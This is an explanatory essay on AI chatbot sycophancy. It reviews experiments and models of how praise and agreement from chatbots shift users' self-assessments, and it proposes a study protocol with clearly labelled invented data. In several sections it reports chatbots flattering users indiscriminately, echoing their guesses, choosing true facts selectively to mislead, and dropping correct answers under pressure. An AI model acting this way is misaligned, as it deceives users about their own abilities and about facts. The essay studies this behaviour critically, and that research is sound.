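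If the averages differ, the biases differ by the same amount, so at least one group is biased. The researcher can conclude this without testing anyone.

Rathje and colleagues found that people rated themselves higher after sycophantic chats. If the ratings express beliefs on a common scale, this difference implies a bias in at least one of the groups, but we need a ground truth to tell which. For example, if the groups averaged 58 and 50 and the truth were 54, both would be wrong.

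A difference between the groups doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly or misjudged a chatbot. If two groups start at 40 per cent when the truth is 50, and everybody knows the chatbots' praise rates, the group with the discerning chatbot will end at 43.5 and the group with the flatterer at 40.1. The discerning chatbot's group then has higher self-estimates but is less biased.

### What real praise is worth

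The rates of 95 and 90 per cent are invented, but measurements of real chatbots suggest they are not absurd. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) scored how much praise each reply contained and compared it with how much the user deserved, given the quality of their contribution and what one would expect from someone like them, such as a child or an engineer. Across ten bands of conversations sorted by deserved praise, deserved praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 in the lowest band to 8.12 in the highest, while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

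The 200-fold figure probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers calculated deserved praise using a formula fitted to their own judgments of which replies went too far. The fitting depended on ranking replies correctly, so the size of the top score may not mean much. Actual praise, which is more useful to a user, more than quadrupled. A user may learn very little from whether GPT-5.4 praised them, but could learn something from how much it did.

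A chatbot's praise is more reliable on some subjects than on others. Human annotators found excessive praise in none of GPT-5.4's replies on economics questions and in 49.6 per cent of its replies on moral reasoning. A user may therefore have good reason to trust praise for a correct calculation but not praise for an ethical argument. Praise is also less reliable when users ask for an opinion. When they added "What do you think?", the share of GPT-5.4's replies with excessive praise rose from 7.1 to 15.2 per cent.

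Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised the least able personas in 67.7 per cent of replies on reasoning problems, and the most able in roughly 51 per cent. Since every persona submitted the same set of answers, praise from this model is slight evidence that it takes the user for a beginner. (Real experts would also give better answers, which pulls the other way.)

Most of the praise was for the user's answer or argument, and much less was for the user as a person. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure self-assessments, but a rational user who hears "that's a strong argument" would discount the compliment for two reasons when judging their own ability. The chatbot may be wrong about the argument, and one strong argument is limited evidence of their ability.

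### When a chatbot echoes what the user already thinks

A chatbot can also mislead a careful reasoner by agreeing with them, even without compliments. In the model that Batista and Griffiths analysed, a user believes each of several hypotheses to some degree. The user guesses one at random, with probability proportional to their belief in it, and asks for more evidence. An honest source supplies real-world examples regardless of the guess, and as these accumulate, the user comes to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic source instead supplies examples that would be typical if the guess were right, and the user treats them as if they came from an honest source.

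With two hypotheses, A and B, the arithmetic is short. Let red examples make up 80 per cent of the total if A is true and 20 per cent if B is true, and let the user give A a probability of 70 per cent. The user names A 70 per cent of the time, so red turns up in

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent

of conversations. After a red example, the user's belief in A rises to 90.3 per cent, and after any other it falls to 36.8. The average is 0.62 × 90.3 + 0.38 × 36.8 = 70, exactly where it started. The calculation never mentions which hypothesis is true, so the average would be the same in either case.

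Batista and Griffiths prove this for any number of hypotheses and, by repeating the argument, for any number of rounds. Individual users become more and more certain of one hypothesis or the other. Their average belief doesn't move, even though they misjudge their source, because red examples arrive exactly as often as they expected.

Agreement and praise should therefore affect self-assessments differently. A chatbot that only agreed with its users would make self-doubters less confident and confident people more so. If everyone started out 50 per cent confident that they were above the median, and half became certain that they were above it and half certain that they were below it, regardless of ability, the mean squared error would double from 0.25 to 0.5. Average confidence would still be 50 per cent, so a study that reported only the average change would find no effect.

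The proof assumes that users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. It seems at least as natural for them to always name their favourite. The user above would then always name A, red would turn up 80 per cent of the time, and the average belief in A would rise from 70 to 80 per cent after one example. In that case, agreement alone could raise the average self-assessment of people who already lean towards thinking well of themselves.

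### The experiment with number triples

To test their account, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated the chance that they were right from 0 to 100, and received another triple from GPT-5.1. Many people first think the rule is "increasing by two", and a reply of 8, 10, 12 will not correct them.

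| How the chatbot chose its triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default GPT) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the default chatbot found the rule about as rarely as people using one instructed to confirm their guesses. People shown random examples found it five times as often.

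The default group appears to have been severely overconfident. Average confidence in another group fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher. Participants were randomly assigned, so the default group should have started at about the same level. Its average confidence then rose by 5.4 points, so its members must have ended up giving their guesses at least a 60 per cent chance of being right, on average, when about 6 per cent were.

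In the group with random examples, 16.1 per cent of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Perhaps people quit when the examples kept contradicting them. Dropout can't account for the main result, because even if everyone missing from the random group had gained 100 points, the group's average would still have fallen by more than 30. It could matter for smaller differences, such as the four points between the confirming chatbot and the default one, but that difference was not statistically significant.

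The experiment supports the claim that selected examples can make people more confident in a wrong idea. But participants were judging a rule, not themselves. They also had no reason to want "increasing by two" to be true, whereas most people would like to be good writers. Batista and Griffiths also note that the task was abstract and the stakes were low.

A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was told to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but was given no instructions about which triples to choose. In this group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, twice the share in the default group, though the difference may be chance because each group had only about a hundred people. These results give no sign that compliments made discovery harder than the default chatbot's choice of examples already did.

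### Ideal reasoners who know about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues simulated users who suspect that their source is biased, which Batista and Griffiths' users did not. In their model a statement is either true or false, and the user starts out 50 per cent confident that it is true. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, again chosen at random in proportion to their belief, and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. With some probability, the rate of sycophancy, the chatbot then says whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of several rates of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood.

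Naive users, who trusted the chatbot completely, became certain of a falsehood more often when it was sycophantic even 10 per cent of the time than when it was impartial. When it was always sycophantic, half of them became certain of the falsehood.

In another version, the chatbot could state only real facts but could choose which one to mention. This restriction helped but did not solve the problem. If a user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot supports it with a real fact 40 per cent of the time. A chatbot that picks the more agreeable of two facts can support it 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), because it fails only when both facts point to the truth. Similarly, a chatbot that comments on an essay by quoting only its best sentences gives the writer the wrong impression, even though every quotation is accurate.

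Chandra and colleagues' informed users knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out from the conversation how often theirs was being sycophantic. They became certain of the falsehood much less often than uninformed users. This still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of sycophancy was between 10 and 50 per cent, but became less common once the rate reached 60 per cent, because heavy flattery is easy to detect. Chandra and colleagues use 50 to 70 per cent as a rough estimate of the rate for leading models. Informed users had more trouble with the chatbot that stuck to real facts, because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

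Being informed protects users only partly, because praise could mean that the writing is good or that the chatbot is a flatterer. Suppose each of the writers thinks their chatbot is equally likely to be discerning or a flatterer. A discerning chatbot praises above-median writers 90 per cent of the time and below-median writers 30 per cent of the time, while a flatterer's rates are 95 and 90 per cent. After one compliment, a user should put the chance that they are above the median and the chance that the chatbot is a flatterer at 61 per cent each. After compliments on five separate pages, if each is independent given the writer's ability, both figures rise to 70 per cent. Praise therefore raises both the user's opinion of their writing and their suspicion of the chatbot, and more praise from the same chatbot can't fully separate the two explanations.

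If half of these users have a discerning chatbot and half have the flatterer, their average belief after one reply is 50 per cent, as the rule requires. The average is 57 per cent among those with the flatterer and 43 per cent among those with the discerning chatbot. An experimenter who gave everyone the flatterer would therefore find a seven-point bias, even though the users had allowed for flattery and reasoned perfectly.

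The same logic limits how alarming the simulations of informed users are. People who have the right model of their sources are calibrated across all of them, so at least 99 per cent of what they believe with 99 per cent confidence is true. If they start from even odds, their chance of becoming that sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that a small fraction of a billion users is still many people. That is a good reason to make chatbots less sycophantic, but it doesn't mean informed users as a whole are miscalibrated.

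### How people really update about themselves

People don't reason like the users in these models, and economists have measured the difference. In a typical experiment, people take a test, state the probability that they scored in the top half, and then receive a hint about whether they did. The researcher tells them how often the hint is right, so they don't have to guess how reliable it is, and any departure from Bayes' rule comes from how they handle the evidence.

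Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people information about their intelligence and beauty. After good news, people updated their beliefs fairly close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, their updating was much less predictable and did not properly reflect the strength of the evidence, and they became averse to learning more. On a neutral subject, the direction of the news made no difference. Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, also found that people gave positive feedback too much weight relative to negative feedback, and changed their beliefs too little overall (conservatism). Both tendencies were much weaker when the subject had nothing to do with the person's ego.

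Later studies conflict. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2025) compared beliefs about oneself, money and neutral facts, and found no difference in how people updated them. Updating was asymmetric and conservative in all three cases, even for neutral facts, where there is no good news to prefer. *Belief updating* reports no asymmetry for purely financial news, with updating close to Bayes' rule. That fits the idea that people protect their egos in particular, but Coutts did find asymmetry in beliefs about money. *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024) says the literature disagrees about both the size and the direction of the bias, then reports a strong asymmetry in a new experiment. Conservatism seems a safer conclusion than asymmetry, and whether people generally favour good news about themselves remains open.

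If people give bad news less weight than good news, a group can become biased without misjudging anything else. Suppose everyone in a group is 50 per cent confident of a favourable conclusion about themselves. Half then get good news and half get bad news, from a hint that is right 75 per cent of the time. If they follow Bayes' rule, their confidence moves to 75 per cent after good news and 25 per cent after bad news, so the average stays at 50. If they give bad news only half its proper weight, by taking the square root of the factor that multiplies their odds, they fall only to 37 per cent after bad news, and the average rises to 56.

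This tendency matters much less with a flattering chatbot, which rarely gives bad news and whose praise carries almost no information. If users who knew the rates of 95 and 90 per cent gave praise double its proper weight and ignored its absence, their average would rise only from 50 to 52.5. With that weighting, users would reach 70 only if they were wrong about those rates. So if a study finds a large rise in sincere self-assessments after nearly indiscriminate praise, users probably misjudged how freely the chatbot gives it, unless they gave praise many times the weight it deserved.

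### Is a misled user miscalibrated?

The misinformed writers reasoned soundly but put their chances at 70 per cent when the truth was 50. Arguably, this should not be called miscalibration. Someone whose thermometer reads two degrees too high is not a bad judge of temperature and does not need training to correct overconfidence. Chandra and colleagues argue that people should not regard delusions fed by chatbots as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. Calling these writers overconfident might well lead readers to think they were vain.

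Calibration also depends on which estimates one counts. The writers may have learned from teachers and editors that good work gets praise 90 per cent of the time and poor work 30 per cent. For feedback from those people, their average belief would correctly stay at 50. If one reply in ten comes from a chatbot, their average across all sources is about 52, and they are nearly calibrated. If half of the replies come from a chatbot, the average is 60. On this view, the writers' habits of judgment were fine, and their estimates became less calibrated because the sources of their feedback changed.

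The counterargument is that these beliefs are wrong and that people act on them. A writer who gives up a salary because they think they have a 75 per cent chance of being good is no better off for having calculated that chance correctly. If a belief is excused whenever it follows from some view of the source, hardly any belief can be criticised, because such a view can always be found. A rise from 50 to 75 per cent is rational for someone who thinks good writers are three times as likely to get praise as bad ones, and a rise to 90 per cent is rational for someone who thinks they are nine times as likely. Unless researchers also measure what users believe about the chatbot, they can explain away any rise.

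The second case is stronger. The misinformed writers are miscalibrated however well they reasoned, just as someone with a faulty thermometer can have excellent judgment and still be wrong about the temperature. But the first case does show that a loss of calibration is not evidence of bad reasoning or vanity, and researchers who find one shouldn't report it as either.

Whether users are at fault depends on why they misjudged the chatbot, and the mistake seems easy to make. *Machine talk*, by Chai, Li and Huang, reports five studies in which consumers were more receptive to flattery from service robots than from people, because they thought that people flatter for selfish reasons and that robots have no motive. It is reasonable to think that a machine has no selfish feelings, but wrong to conclude that nothing pushes it to flatter, because its training may well have rewarded replies that users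 liked.

Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also seem to have had trouble recognising an unreliable source. In a separate test where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the default chatbot's accuracy was 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version's was 8.7 per cent. Trustworthiness ratings from people who talked to one or the other did not differ significantly. However, these people had discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, which gave them little chance to notice a chatbot abandoning a fact.

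Users notice some flattery. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. They became sceptical when it adopted their opinion and complimented them, but less so when it adopted their opinion without the compliments. Open praise may therefore be easier to discount than quiet agreement, which would make the misinformed writers less typical of real users than they seem.

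People may sometimes make this mistake because they prefer the account of the chatbot that flatters them. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) offers some laboratory evidence. Participants judged which of two urns a signal came from when two different models could explain the signal. Paying them more if it came from one particular urn raised their reported belief in that urn by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect was largest among people who adopt whichever model fits the evidence best, about a third of the sample, perhaps because wishful thinking can also influence which model they choose.

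The writers would have been protected if they had compared both explanations and chosen the one that better fit the praise. Praise is 92.5 per cent likely from the flatterer and 60 per cent likely from the discerning chatbot, so they would have settled on the flatterer and moved only to 51 per cent. Those who ended at 75 per cent either never considered that the chatbot might be a flatterer or considered it and preferred to think it was discerning. Even an explicit warning might not have been enough. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Razi found that people continued to learn from information marked as false, and that false good news about their future influenced them more than false bad news did.

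## A study design that can separate the explanations

A warning about flattery is also useful in experiments. If a mistaken view of the chatbot has raised people's self-assessments, those assessments should fall back once people learn that it praised everybody. The protocol below leads up to this test, using logic problems, which have right answers, in two sessions a week apart.

1. Participants solve two equally hard sets of 20 logic problems without AI, and write out their reasoning for three problems in the first set. They do not learn their scores.
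2. They state the chance that their score on the second set falls in the lowest, second, third and highest quarter of everyone in the study. The researchers pay for accuracy.
3. They say how many people out of every 100 in each quarter they think the chatbot would praise.
4. The chatbot responds to their written reasoning. At random, a third of participants get no verdict, a third get an accurate one, and a third get praise whatever they wrote.
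5. They state their chances again, and choose between a bonus that depends on their score and one that depends on luck.
6. A week later they state their chances again, then solve a third set of problems.
7. The researchers tell them how often the chatbot praised people in each quarter, and they state their chances one last time.

None of the studies discussed here combines all seven steps, but several recent experiments and registered plans contain important parts of them.

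### Two tests and a paid estimate

The accurate chatbot bases its feedback on participants' scores on the first set of problems, and their scores on the second set are the ground truth for their self-assessments. If one set were used for both, the chatbot could tell a lucky guesser that their reasoning is better than most people's. A participant who believed this could then seem better calibrated, because their self-assessment would be checked against the same lucky score.

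Essays can replace the logic problems if enough people grade each one. The closest existing template is *Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026), in which 847 people wrote a short essay about a picture. Ten evaluators graded each essay from 1 to 5, with a reliability of 0.80. If that is the reliability of the ten grades averaged together, a single grade would have a reliability of only about 0.29, so one teacher's mark would be a poor ground truth.

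The expected percentile is the average of the quarters' midpoints (12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5), weighted by the stated chances. To pay participants for these answers, Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, suggests a series of choices between a prize if the event happens and a lottery with a p per cent chance of the same prize. Someone who gives themselves a 30 per cent chance of being in the top quarter should bet on their score when p is below 30 and take the lottery when it is above. They only have to type "30", and the computer fills in the choices. One question from the whole study, picked at random, counts for payment.

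Researchers disagree about whether payment helps. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that explaining the binarised scoring rule made reports less truthful, but Healy and Kagel found very little misreporting on easy questions and report that the earlier result depends on the interface. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared methods online and found that payment rules did no better than simply asking, and that the binarised rule did worse (summarised by 190researchblog in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*). Benoît, Perry and Reuben chose not to pay for estimates.

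Participants in the online comparison had little reason to exaggerate because they were reporting "induced" beliefs, which are probabilities supplied by the researchers. People who have just been complimented on their reasoning do have a reason to exaggerate, so it seems worth paying them for accuracy and briefly explaining that answering honestly is their best strategy. Participants should also give one ordinary, unpaid rating of their reasoning, from 1 to 7, for comparison.

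### What each group hears

The accurate chatbot tells participants who scored in the top half on the first set that their reasoning is stronger than most people's, and tells the rest that theirs is weaker. The flattering chatbot tells everyone that their reasoning is stronger. In the no-verdict group, the chatbot discusses participants' reasoning just as warmly and confidently but doesn't judge or correct it. Participants need to know in advance that a computer decides at random whether the chatbot gives a verdict, or they might take the lack of one as criticism.

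The accurate group is there to test whether the study can detect an improvement. If even truthful verdicts don't reduce people's errors, finding that praise made no difference would be weak evidence that praise has no effect.

*AI Engagement, Belief Formation, and Human Capital Investment* (Nguyen, Pham Thi Kim and To The, 2026) is a registered study plan that similarly separates feedback from practice. It assigns 360 Vietnamese students to no session, to practice problems with an AI tool, or to the same practice followed by the AI's forecast of their chance of passing a harder course. Comparing the two practice groups isolates the forecast's effect. Before and after, students answer an identically worded question about their own chance of earning at least a B in the harder course. The plan's weakness is that only students who enrol in that course will get a grade to check their estimates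 against, and the forecast may affect who enrols.

Participants shouldn't tell the chatbot what they think of their own work, because it may simply repeat their opinion. In a benchmark test reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, adding "I really like" to a request made the default model's feedback more positive in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. The same paper's writing study has two safeguards worth copying. Participants could not paste text into their first drafts, and the chatbot had instructions not to rewrite those drafts.

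Researchers can also vary agreement instead of praise. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment in which 800 people answer 30 questions and see an AI's answer to each. The AI agrees with right answers 75 per cent of the time. It agrees with wrong answers 45 per cent of the time in the more sycophantic version and 25 per cent in the less sycophantic one, so it is 1.7 times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one in the first version and 3 times as likely in the second. Participants then predict their score on ten final questions, and the researchers measure how far off they are. This may understate the harm from sycophancy, because participants also see the correct answers to the first 30 questions and can use them to judge their own ability.

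### The week's wait and the disclosure

A delay of a few minutes is probably too short to tell a lasting change from a brief one. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann found no detectable difference between people who reported their beliefs directly after feedback and those who did so 15 minutes later, and also questioned participants after a month. A week is a compromise, since more people drop out over longer delays. Benoît, Perry and Reuben withheld all payment until writers had finished both sessions within three weeks, and only 22 of 900 failed to return.

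The third set of problems shows whether praise changed how well people reason. If it did, the earlier scores would be too outdated to check the later estimates against.

The disclosure is simple for the flattering chatbot, because it praised everyone in every quarter. Researchers who test an ordinary chatbot must first measure its praise rates by running it on work from each quarter. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly calculated praise rates for simulated users in five bands of ability.

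Learning that feedback is uninformative does not always cancel its effect. Murad and Starmer (2021), in *Confidence snowballing and relative performance feedback*, had people in groups of four judge which of two circles contained more dots. After each round, the top two joined the top two from another group, and the bottom two joined the bottom two from another group. Coming in the top half was therefore uninformative about a person's chances in the new group. Participants who knew this still became more confident after hearing they had come in the top half, and less confident after hearing they had come in the bottom half. Confidence stayed stable and well calibrated among those who got no feedback.

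Participants may also take the disclosure as a hint that they should lower their estimates. To account for this and for the effect of asking again, the researchers can tell a random half of each group the true praise rates and the other half an unrelated fact about the chatbot, and pay both halves for accuracy. They tell the second half the true rates when the study ends.

### The primary outcome and the number of people

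For someone whose expected percentile is a before the chat and b after it, and whose percentile on the second set is T, the change in squared error is

(b − T)² − (a − T)².

The primary outcome is the average of this change in the praised group minus the average in the no-verdict group. A positive result means that praise made self-assessments less accurate than they would otherwise have been. The researchers should register this outcome in advance. They should also report the difference in bias, as well as discrimination, measured as the gap between the average estimates of the strongest and weakest quarters.

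A study whose only registered outcome is a self-rating can't show whether AI feedback makes self-assessments less calibrated. *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias* (Fisman and Wang, 2026) describes a planned field experiment in which about 400 students work with AI, with another person or under a control condition. The only outcome it lists is self-perceived competence.

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

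n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The constant 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For d = 0.2, the formula with unrounded constants gives 393 people per group, or 1,179 across three groups. If 10 per cent drop out, the researchers need to recruit 437 per group.

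Registered studies do not always plan for enough participants. Nguyen and colleagues want to detect a rise from 35 to 47 per cent in enrolment in the harder course, using a stricter 2.5 per cent significance level because they make two comparisons. They need about 315 students per group by the standard formula for percentages, but they plan for 120, which would give them roughly a 37 per cent chance of detecting such a rise.

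Testing claims about subgroups requires far more people. Suppose praise has the same effect, d = 0.2, on insecure and confident users, and each subgroup makes up half of the sample. With about 196 people per condition in each subgroup, a study has only about a 51 per cent chance of finding a significant effect in any one subgroup. Around half of such studies would therefore find a significant effect in only one subgroup, and researchers might report that praise affects only insecure people.

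The right test compares the two effects directly. The difference between them has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference of 0.2 takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size, or about 1,570 per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 6,280 per group.

The choice of bonus is also a weak test in a study of this size. Benoît, Perry and Reuben let 377 writers choose between a prize for ranking in the top three of ten and a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Writers whose estimates were one standard deviation higher were 25 percentage points more likely to choose the ranking prize. If belief causes that difference, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations would shift choices by only five percentage points, and detecting that would take about 1,300 people per group.

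The choice is still worth including because people act on such beliefs. *Beliefs and actions* (2018) reports an experiment in which raising people's confidence made them more likely to choose pay that depended on their ability, which left the less able worse off. But if a study with 393 people per group finds no change in choices, beliefs may still have changed.

### Each user's rational benchmark

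How far a particular user should have revised their self-assessment after praise depends on how they think the source works. Without knowing that, there is no unique Bayesian answer, as Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process). In the experiments in *Managing Self-Confidence*, 656 students were told how the feedback worked, which avoided this problem. Chatbot users don't have this information, so step 3 of the protocol is to ask them what they assume.

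The calculation multiplies the probability a user assigns to each quarter by the praise rate they stated for it, then divides each product by the sum of the products. In this example, the user's expected percentile starts at 50.

| Quarter | Belief before | Stated praise rate | Product | Benchmark after praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 6% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
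| Third | 30% | 70% | 21% | 35% |
| Highest | 20% | 90% | 18% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% | 100% |

The benchmark is an expected percentile of

0.10 × 12.5 + 0.25 × 37.5 + 0.35 × 62.5 + 0.30 × 87.5 = 58.75.

If the user reports 59 after praise, that is almost exactly what their own assumptions support, while a report of 70 would be about 11 points too high. If the chatbot had instead called their reasoning weaker than most people's, the same method would give 36.9 after subtracting each praise rate from 100.

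The user may suspect that the chatbot flatters everyone. This doesn't change the calculation for a single verdict, as long as the stated rates are averages over the kinds of chatbot the user thinks possible. But each compliment is also evidence about which kind of chatbot it is, so the suspicion matters after several compliments, which is a good reason to give each user only one verdict.

Participants state the praise rates before they hear the verdict, so they can't choose rates that justify a conclusion they like. Being asked about the rates may make them suspicious of flattery. Leaving the question out for a random fifth of each group would show whether people respond more strongly to praise when they haven't been asked.

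Real compliments come in free text, which rules out an exact benchmark. Benoît, Perry and Reuben acknowledge this limit in their own study, in which writers estimated their average grade before and after reading one evaluator's comments. As a looser test, they checked whether writers moved their estimates towards the grade that this evaluator had given but not shown them. On average, writers moved about 45 per cent of the way.

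The comments were kinder than the evaluators' real opinions. Comments written for the writer about an essay graded 2 were about as positive as confidential comments about an essay graded 3. Yet writers with middling expectations lowered their estimates when the hidden grade was low, so they seem to have discounted the kindness. This evidence is indirect, since no writers read the confidential comments. The experiment, run in August 2022, also used human evaluators, and people may be less practised at discounting a chatbot's politeness.

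Departures from the Bayesian benchmark need not come from vanity, because people also depart from it when judging strangers. Kovach and colleagues had 377 people estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, then revise their estimate after seeing an AI's opinion. People revised most when the AI contradicted a confident estimate and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Bayes' rule normally predicts the largest revisions from people who are unsure. The pattern was much the same whether or not participants had information about the AI's accuracy.

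People who are sure they reason badly may overreact to praise simply because it contradicts that belief. To test this, researchers can show participants another person's work and ask them to estimate that person's chances of success before and after learning that the chatbot praised it. If participants overshoot the benchmark by as much for a stranger as for themselves, self-flattery does not explain the error.

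### From results to verdicts

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Squared error falls, compared with the no-verdict group | Improved calibration |
| Squared error rises, compared with the no-verdict group | Worse calibration |
| Estimates rise to the benchmarks and return after disclosure | Sound inference from a misjudged source |
| Estimates rise past the benchmarks and stay up after disclosure | Updating beyond the benchmark |
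| The unpaid rating rises, but paid estimates and choices do not | A changed answer only |
| People who rated themselves low rise equally with and without praise | Regression to the mean |

More than one explanation can be right at once, and some results will be harder to classify. If estimates rise past the benchmarks but fall back after disclosure, people may have trusted the chatbot more than their stated praise rates implied, or they may have lowered their estimates because they thought the researchers expected it. Comparing them with the half of the group that heard an unrelated fact can't distinguish these possibilities, but a change in their choice of bonus would suggest they weren't just trying to please the researchers.

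### An invented data set

The following numbers are invented. Each group has 400 people, 100 from each quarter. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a quarter gives the same estimate and has a true percentile at that quarter's midpoint, and the accurate chatbot is always right. Before the chat, people in the four quarters, from weakest to strongest, estimate their percentiles at 44, 48, 52 and 56.

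| Invented results | No verdict | Accurate verdict | Praise for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates after the chat, by quarter | 46, 50, 54, 58 | 34, 38, 66, 70 | 54, 58, 62, 66 |
| Average estimate before | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average estimate after | 52 | 52 | 60 |
| Squared error before | 551 | 551 | 551 |
| Squared error after | 555 | 195 | 651 |
| Gap between strongest and weakest quarters | 12 | 36 | 12 |
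| Average estimate a week later | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Average estimate after disclosure | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| Chose the bonus that depends on score | 40% | 41% | 50% |

Squared error rose by 100 in the praised group and by 4 in the no-verdict group, so the primary outcome, the difference between these increases, is 96, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 143. Praise made self-assessments less accurate overall. It added eight points of bias and left discrimination unchanged, while accurate verdicts tripled the gap in self-assessments between the strongest and weakest quarters. Only the weaker half became less accurate, because people in the stronger half had underrated themselves and praise moved their self-assessments closer to the truth.

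Now suppose that the benchmarks, calculated for each person, average 58 in the praised group. Estimates in that group rose by ten points, but two of those points also appeared when participants received no verdict, probably because they were asked twice. The participants' own assumptions about the chatbot justified the other eight. Most of the rise was still there a week later, it affected a choice about money, and it almost disappeared after disclosure. These results would mean that the feedback made calibration worse because participants reasoned soundly but misjudged the chatbot.

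Different assumptions would change the conclusion without changing any of the estimates. If participants had said beforehand that the chatbot praises nearly everyone, the benchmarks might average 51, and most of the rise would count as updating beyond the benchmarks. Also, if all three groups had begun ten points lower and risen by the same amounts, praise would have reduced squared error by 64 relative to no verdict, and the researchers would report improved calibration.

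Real data would be noisier. If individual changes in the praised and no-verdict groups also varied with a standard deviation of ten points, the effect on squared error would be only about 0.16 standard deviations, and the study would need about 640 people per group for 80 per cent power. Far fewer people would be needed to detect the eight-point difference in average estimates, which may be one reason researchers so often report only the average.

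### Limits of the protocol

The design uses a fixed sentence of praise to make an exact benchmark possible, but a real chatbot's praise may be more convincing because it refers to details of the user's work. Researchers could add a group that uses an ordinary chatbot, though they would have to apply the looser test from *Performance-Feedback* to that group instead of an exact benchmark.

Some participants will not believe the verdict. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), people learning to program received feedback that supposedly came from either an AI or a human teaching assistant. Those who doubted that the assistant was real wrote shorter programs than people who were told their feedback came from an AI and who waited just as long for it. Researchers should ask at the end whether participants thought the chatbot had really assessed their work, but keep the doubters in the main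 analysis, since people who doubt praise may differ from people who believe it.

One verdict is also very little exposure to AI feedback. The median participant in Batista and Griffiths' experiment finished in 5.4 minutes, and the writers in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* averaged about three exchanges per email. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year may come to discount its compliments or depend on them, and this protocol can't show which. The protocol also covers only one skill. People may know much less about how a chatbot judges poems than about how it judges logic, and for a trait like morality there may be no second test to check their self-assessments against.

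### A checklist for published claims

- Did the study measure people, or only the chatbot? Flattery by a model doesn't guarantee the expected effect on users, as Conlon and Schwardmann found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.
- Did the chatbot comment on the users or help them with the task?
- Is there an independent score for the same quality that people rated?
- What happened to a randomly assigned group that got no praise?
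- Do the researchers report squared or absolute error, or only an average rise?
- If the claim is about insecure or unskilled users, did the researchers compare the same kind of users in both groups and test the difference between the effects?
- Did anyone ask what users believed about the chatbot?
- Did anything change besides an unpaid rating made straight after the chat?
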